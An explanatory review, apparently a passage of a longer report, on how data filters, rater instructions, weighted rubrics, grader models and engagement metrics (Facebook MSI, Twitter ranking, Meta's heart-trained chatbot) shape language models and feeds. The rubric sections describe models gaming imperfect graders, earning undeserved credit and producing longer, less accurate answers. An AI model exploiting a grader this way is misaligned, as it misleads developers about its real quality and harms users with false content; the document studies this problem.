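Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), went back to reference text but chose a different kind. Their roughly 200,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes, the pipeline paired each forum question with its top answers by karma, so Reddit votes again helped to define good text.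 The bad examples were random web pages. The team trained fastText, a fast word-based classifier, on these examples instead of using a prompt, and kept the top 10% of documents. Together with earlier cleaning, this reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the reference text matters. They trained models with 7 billion parameters in the same way on differently filtered text:

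| Examples of good text | Share kept | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| A mix like GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The Core score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. Several of these models did no better than that, so the Core column is more informative here.

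### How benchmarks choose the corpus

Li and colleagues adopted the filter in the top row because the model trained on the text it selected scored best. Penedo and colleagues also used benchmark scores to choose filters. They trained more than 70 small models that differed only in their data, and compared the results on eight benchmarks. To find simple filtering rules, they computed over 50 statistics about web pages, turned them into 16 candidate rules and kept the three that most improved the average score. One of the three removes any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. They also used benchmarks to set FineWeb-Edu's cut-off. A threshold of 3 gave the best balance between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

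The benchmarks therefore indirectly determine which text enters the corpus. Engineers choose these benchmarks partly for practical reasons. Penedo and colleagues wanted tests on which small models beat guessing, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. None of their eight benchmarks covers verse or dialect, so a filter that discards both loses no points for it. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that tests closer to the way people use language models might be a more reliable guide. Li and colleagues found that people's ratings of quality were of limited value for finding useful training text, so human judgement was not an easy alternative.

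By these measures, filtering works well. With the same model size and 350 billion training tokens, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The gain was larger on ARC, the test closest to the prompt. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing power to train, though the two models differ in more than their data. The DCLM team also found that removing text that overlapped with MMLU questions did not lower its model's score, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the result.

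Stricter filtering does not always help. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared training sets of equal size that a GPT-3-style filter had selected with varying strictness. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering made the models in that comparison worse at their tasks. This fits the pattern of a proxy, here the filter's score for text quality, that fails when developers select too strongly for it.

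### Filtering in other languages

Most of this work began in English, and many languages lack enough good reference text to train a classifier. One solution is to apply the English standard to other languages. Seto and colleagues used only English reference text to filter French, German and Chinese pages, and improved models in those languages by 2–4%. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) applies FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale to Romanian.

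*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to more than 100 languages. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, machine-translated about 5 million pages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict each score from the original page, and kept the top 10% of text in each language. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the FineWeb-Edu version raised the average benchmark score from 38.5% to 41.4%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the DCLM version raised it only from 52.9% to 53.4%, but the filter chose only the last 63 billion training tokens, after the model had already trained on 9.5 trillion others.

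Those averages provide little evidence about smaller languages. Outside English and the 20 largest other languages, the researchers had too few benchmarks to test trained models properly. For languages ranked 21 to 100, they checked whether the classifier could separate synthetic encyclopedia articles from ordinary web pages. They also compared its scores with those of three language models given a prompt like FineWeb-Edu's. Neither check tests whether the filtered text produces a better model.

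The team also tested for cultural bias. Its filter did about as well as another multilingual filter on questions about regional and cultural knowledge, which suggests that the adaptation adds no bias of its own. However, this comparison would not reveal a preference that both filters share, and the team limits its conclusion to cases where the original English classifier is unbiased.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026), from another EPFL project, describes a filter whose examples of good text include questions from multilingual MMLU and from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. The researchers later evaluated models on versions of both. The filter raised average scores from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish. Scores also rose on tests that were not among the examples, so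 resemblance to the test questions is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The researchers could not determine whether the classifier recognises good content or only formatting that the reference datasets share.

### From the corpus to the model's answers

Pre-training with cross-entropy loss pushes a model to match the proportions of its text, so a skewed filter should produce a skewed model. Penedo and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity rose from 247 with FineWeb to 575 with FineWeb-Edu on tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on tweets in white-aligned English. The educational filter thus widened the gap between the two kinds of tweet from a factor of 2.5 to 3. On scientific papers from one online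 archive, perplexity fell from 32 to 23.

However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts a dialect poorly may still give its speakers good answers, especially after post-training. Gururangan and colleagues cite studies which found that dialogue systems performed worse with minority dialects of English and that GPT-3 repeated stereotypes about minorities. Those studies examined finished systems, so they cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the raw web. The paper leaves the link between filtering and model behaviour to future work. A direct test would train two models on differently filtered text, give both the same post-training and compare their answers to the same users.

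## Who writes the instructions for raters and graders

After training a model on filtered text, its developers need judgements of its answers. The results depend on who makes those judgements and what instructions they follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes both in detail for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

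### InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the model's answers to train the reward model. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

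OpenAI's researchers first screened candidates by checking how often each one agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They looked for agreement of roughly 75% or more, so the test favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did. They also graded the candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

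The contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. A separate group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed on 77%. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison, so the data rarely showed where a second rater would have disagreed.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Individual raters therefore made little difference, but the test did not include people outside this pool, who might have chosen differently.

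### What the instructions put first

When the contractors produced training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because the researchers said truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They left the question of when the model should refuse a request to later work.

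Whether the instructions put helpfulness or truthfulness first can change which answer an AI system favors. In a made-up case, a customer asks for a summary of a report. Answer A covers every point but includes an invented figure, while answer B is accurate but leaves out two points. Suppose raters choose A 73% of the time when the instructions put helpfulness first, and B 73% of the time when they put truthfulness first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is one point higher than B's in the first case and one point lower in the second. If the AI system starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 1 raises A's share to 73% in the first case and lowers it to 27% in the second.

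OpenAI used a much smaller β of 0.02. At that setting, the exponential formula turns a reward gap of 0.1 into odds of about 148 to 1, although such a gap means raters chose the better-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time. Real training stops well short of the formula's ideal result, but with a low β, a small change in the instructions could still turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

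Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model could know. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers did not test their explanation by training a second model without the instruction, and they say that the exact effect of different instructions needs more study.

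Putting helpfulness first may also have made InstructGPT's output more toxic in some cases. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. One would expect this from raters who put the user's request above harmlessness, but GPT-3 was also worse at following instructions in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that priority.

The InstructGPT paper says that the model reflects the preferences of three groups: the raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. It does not claim that the model reflects human values in general. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. The paper adds that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform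 longer, which those people may not want.

### Scoring with a weighted rubric

A ranking shows which answer a rater preferred but not why. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers instead give the grader, a language model, a list of weighted criteria to check each answer against. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every prompt, rubrics for a single prompt, and rubrics that developers or models revise during training.

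HealthBench is a test from 2025 made up of 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, covering matters such as accuracy, safety and communication. Researchers also train models on HealthBench. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used 3,600 of the conversations for training and kept the other 1,400 for evaluation. In a sample they used to estimate costs, each conversation had an average of 11.6 criteria.

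HealthBench's scoring formula is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer loses points for meeting them. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. The rubric and answers below are invented.

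| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | Met | Not met |

Answer A scores (5 + 3 + 4 − 3) / 12 = 0.75, and answer B scores (5 + 3) / 12 = 0.67, so A wins. If the rubric writer changes the penalty for a false statement from −3 to −6, A's score falls to 0.50 and B wins. At −4 the answers tie. The writer has to decide whether a false statement should lose more points than a list of warning signs earns, and a physician and an engineer might decide differently.

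The weights matter even when the scores are close. Many researchers train on rubrics with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of only A and B, the answer with the higher reward would get +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differed by 0.01 or by 0.5. Changing the penalty to −6 would make training favor the other answer. Plesner and colleagues use groups of eight, in which the size of the differences matters more.

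A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious omission. An answer that suggested a safer painkiller and listed the urgent symptoms, but never warned about ibuprofen, would still score 7/12, or 0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Huawei that prevents this. The rubric marks some criteria as essential, and an answer gets a reward of zero if it fails any one of them or only partly meets two or more.

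### Who supplies the tasks, rubrics and graders

Language models can now write the grading criteria as well as apply them. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon Web Services in which a language model studied incorrect solutions to problems with known answers and wrote about 250 error patterns for each subject. A language model then checked new solutions against the list and rewarded a solution only if no error applied. A small model trained this way came close to the accuracy of one trained on verified answers, with less than a fifth as many known answers.

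The table compares five projects, including *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). "Frontier models" are the most capable models available.

| Project | Tasks | Instructions or rubrics | Judgements during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, OpenAI | Prompts from customers and contractors | OpenAI's researchers | Contractors, through a reward model |
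| Mahmoud and colleagues, Scale AI | Existing medical and science questions | RubricHub, an automated pipeline | Language models made by OpenAI |
| Plesner and colleagues, ETH Zurich and Handshake AI | HealthBench, and PRBench for law and finance | Physicians for HealthBench, other experts for PRBench | Language models from several developers |
| Yu and colleagues, Huawei | Existing questions about images | Several frontier models, whose proposals a further step merges | A grader that Huawei trained on frontier models' scores |
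| Weir and colleagues, Amazon | Existing problem collections | A language model that studied earlier errors | A language model |

OpenAI offered InstructGPT to customers. The other four projects are research experiments, so the same companies may use different methods for their products.

Scale AI supplied raters to OpenAI in 2022, and its role in this work has grown since then. Four of the six researchers on its 2026 study also helped create PRBench. In Huawei's experiment, frontier models proposed the criteria and produced the scores used to train the grader. The earlier choices those models' developers made about what counts as a good answer could therefore influence Huawei's model, even though the developers took no part in the project.

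Even with a fixed rubric, the choice of grader can affect the result. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI research assistants from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 65 expert-written questions with 931 criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Google's assistant scored 0.692 and OpenAI's 0.620, a statistically significant difference. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, Google's assistant led by 0.810 to 0.771, and the difference was not significant. An earlier evaluation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 had put OpenAI's assistant slightly ahead, at 0.703 to 0.693. The choice of grader could also affect which of two versions of a model a developer picks.

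### How grader errors grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains against an unreliable grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

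The table shows how the graders' decisions compared with the panel's majority vote before training began. Each percentage is a share of all decisions about individual criteria.

| Grader and subject | Agreed with the panel | Gave credit that the panel refused | Refused credit that the panel gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
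| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated how much of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini.

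The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics the models had not trained on. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

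- **Partial answers (36.0%).** The criterion asked for several things, and the grader gave credit for only some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both. This suggests that checking written criteria is difficult in general, and that a better grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

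### Random errors and exploitable errors

A grader's error rate alone doesn't show how much harm its errors will do. Suppose a grader reverses each decision at random with probability e. A criterion that an answer meets then earns credit with probability 1 − e, and one that it fails earns credit with probability e. On average, the difference between any two answers' rewards is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With a 20% error rate, answer A's lead of 0.083 over answer B would shrink to 0.05. The grader would sometimes score B higher, but A would still lead on average, so training would move in the same direction with more noise. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), in which random errors of up to 20% in the tests of computer code lowered the trained model's score by only about one point.

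An exploitable error favours a particular kind of answer. Suppose a grader always counts the phrase "see a doctor if it gets worse" as a list of urgent symptoms, and 2% of the model's answers use it. Each of these answers gains 4 undeserved points out of 12, or 0.33. If all the answers otherwise score the same and β is 0.1, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(3.33), or about 28, which raises its share of answers from 2% to 36%. The grader's error rate rises by the same amount even though the grader hasn't changed, so a test on the original model's answers would have missed most of the problem.

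Huawei's method leaves less room for such errors. When a program can check a criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value, such as a date, from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it cannot supply it when the answer leaves it out. In audits, Yu and colleagues found that this arrangement reduced undeserved credit. The full method also raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training that rewarded only correct final answers, though that gain includes the effect of the rubrics.

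### Whether a cheap grader is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* appears to contradict Scale AI's findings. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and selected 12 graders from 52 candidates. The graders came from the range that developers use, so their errors were real rather than random noise. Three frontier models then scored the trained models' answers.

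Greater agreement with the frontier models did not always make a grader better for training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on HealthBench after training with Grok 4.20 as the grader, 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok did. The researchers estimate that grading 1,000 HealthBench answers costs $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across medicine, law and finance, training with Gemma produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each comparison.

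The results are more limited than the title suggests. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing how the trained models performed, and a developer with a new task wouldn't have that information. They also tested a rule that picks the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy, or the cheapest of all if none qualifies. This achieved 82% of the available improvement overall, but only 46% on HealthBench's mixture of hard and easier conversations. LFM2 24B left the smallest model worse than before training, as did the 8-billion-parameter model when it graded its own answers.

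The two studies are compatible. Plesner and colleagues compared models after training and did not test whether the models had learned to exploit their graders. In the Scale AI experiment, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini also kept three-quarters of its peak HealthBench gain. Someone who saw only its final score would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was a somewhat worse grader and missed the growing share of undeserved credit.

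A developer therefore has reason to check a cheap grader during training as well as before it. Checking with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no other model. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap between the two probabilities narrows. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores, and it stopped improving at about the same time as they did.

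### What a rubric leaves out

Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. To test for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the original medical model with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

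On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The original model also won more often in the other three runs when the panel did not use the rubrics. The better grader roughly halved the loss in overall quality in medicine and reduced it further in science, but did not eliminate it.

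The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can mislead. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench were more balanced, but 76.1% of their weight still went to things an answer should contain. During training, the model met more of the criteria about what to include, but its answers grew longer and made more false claims.

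This evidence is correlational, and each run used a single random seed. The judges of overall quality were also language models, whose preferences may differ from those of patients or doctors. Even so, the result shows a limitation of the study by Plesner and colleagues. They scored their trained models with the same kind of rubric they used in training, so they would have missed any fault the rubrics did not cover.

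Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for specific faults but have not yet tested this approach. Such penalties need a grader that can detect the faults. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with labels for the length of each answer. It identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

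## Engagement as the target in Meta's feed and chatbots

Developers pay raters to judge answers. A company with a popular product can also record what its users do, at almost no cost per judgement. Such measures, including replies, reactions, time spent and return visits, are usually called *engagement*. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has used engagement first to rank people's posts and later to train chatbots.

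### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the point values for the *Wall Street Journal*:

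| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook's software ranked a feed by predicting how likely each post was to produce each kind of interaction and combining the predictions into a score. Suppose that, per 1,000 views, a holiday photo is predicted to get 100 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 2 long comments, while an insult aimed at a politician is predicted to get 20 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 15 long comments from people arguing. With likes worth 1 point, reactions 5 and long comments 30, and leaving out other multipliers, the photo scores 100 + 50 + 60 = 210 and the insult scores 20 + 100 + 450 = 570. If "angry"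 reactions were worth zero, the insult would still score 470, because most of its points come from the comments.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were doing best. One, a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If Facebook counted all those comments as significant, they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had its own reasons to complain, but Facebook's data scientists took up his point in a memo.

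### Who set the weights, and why

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He cited research that passive viewing was bad for people, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The documents also show a commercial motive. Metz reports in CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and that Facebook drew up the new metric that December. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as expected, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The company had succeeded by its own measures, but when its data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

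Facebook's engineers set the five-point weight for emoji reactions in 2017, before MSI, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in the *Washington Post*. The engineers reasoned that a reaction takes one more step than a like and so indicates a stronger impression. The company also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. At one time, live video counted for up to 600 times the usual amount.

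A staff member warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." The formula also raised a post's score for every angry reaction, whether the reader was angry with the post or about its subject. Zuckerberg once advised a user to press "angry" to show dislike, but doing so would make Facebook show that user more similar posts.

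In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook had already cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four in 2018. A proposal to cut the weights of several reactions further, in some versions to zero, circulated from July 2019. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because it would have treated some emotions differently from others. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set anger to zero and "love" and "sad" to two likes.

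According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Anger may not have been the only cause of the problem, since the same overhaul stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a less angry feed would make users less active on Facebook.

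The magazine Reason objected that press coverage made too much of anger, because "love" had the same weight and users clicked it about 25 times as often. The totals support this: at five points each, a week's 429 million angry reactions would come to about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes. But a feed ranks individual posts, so a reaction that is rare overall can still raise the ranking of posts that receive many of them. A stronger objection to the focus on anger is that comments and reshares counted for up to six times as much as any emoji.

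### A metric that vetoed its own corrections

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality of content, tried to reduce the weight on reshares. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test, on a condition she recorded in her memo of the meeting: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore using MSI both to rank posts and to decide whether it could fix the ranking.

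Another safeguard failed because Facebook had set no upper limit on a post's score. The company could penalise a suspect post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of a feed.

Publishers and politicians could change their behaviour to suit the target, unlike the hospital patients in the risk-score study. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its tone. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the *Journal* in reply that a ranking change was not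 the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but Facebook staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the ranking rewarded people for adding to those divisions.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Facebook documents contain no comparison that outsiders can check. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made one for Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's software at the time ranked tweets by the predicted chance of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for two minutes.

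In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets of tweets for the same person separates the effect of the ranking from that person's choice of whom to follow. The table gives differences in standard deviations, the usual way to compare outcomes measured on different scales.

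| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

When asked directly, Twitter users only slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement ranking overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than the newest tweets. Experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, which the company could take as proof that they preferred it.

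The researchers also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The top ten were then less angry, less partisan and less hostile. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common, so asking people what they want has its own bias. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

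Twenty tweets are a small pool to rank, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The study also measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on how people felt about the other party.

### Court findings on engaging design

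Courts have since heard claims that Meta designed its products to keep young people using them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Meta has appealed and disputes the jury's conclusion that it set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook.

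None of these cases produced a ruling on the 2018 point values. A settlement does not establish fault, and the verdict concerned harm to a young user, not the accuracy of a ranking metric. Plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles case blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta intends to appeal that decision too.

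### From ranking posts to writing replies

A feed can only reorder what people have already posted. When a company trains a chatbot on engagement, it changes the text itself.

Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, published an early example in 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The company trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to select the highest-scoring of several candidate replies (best-of-n selection). In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

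Meta went further and trained the model on a user signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe experiments with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to supply training data, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and was clearly positive or negative. They also considered thumbs up and thumbs down. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", which they check later.

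The researchers measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation with retention, even after the researchers accounted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. This doesn't show that answers that earn hearts make people return, because people who already like a product may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

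Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They used these to train a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. Based on these results, they propose that new versions pass a check on this score before release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that the score on its own would mostly measure positive tone.

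### What a weight on hearts changed

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on trained annotators' judgements. The versions differed in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each task counted in training, not how to combine the scores for a single answer. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

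| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers that broke safety rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Acceptable requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is large in relative terms, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for that gain and just under 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned versions by user, and one user may send many prompts.

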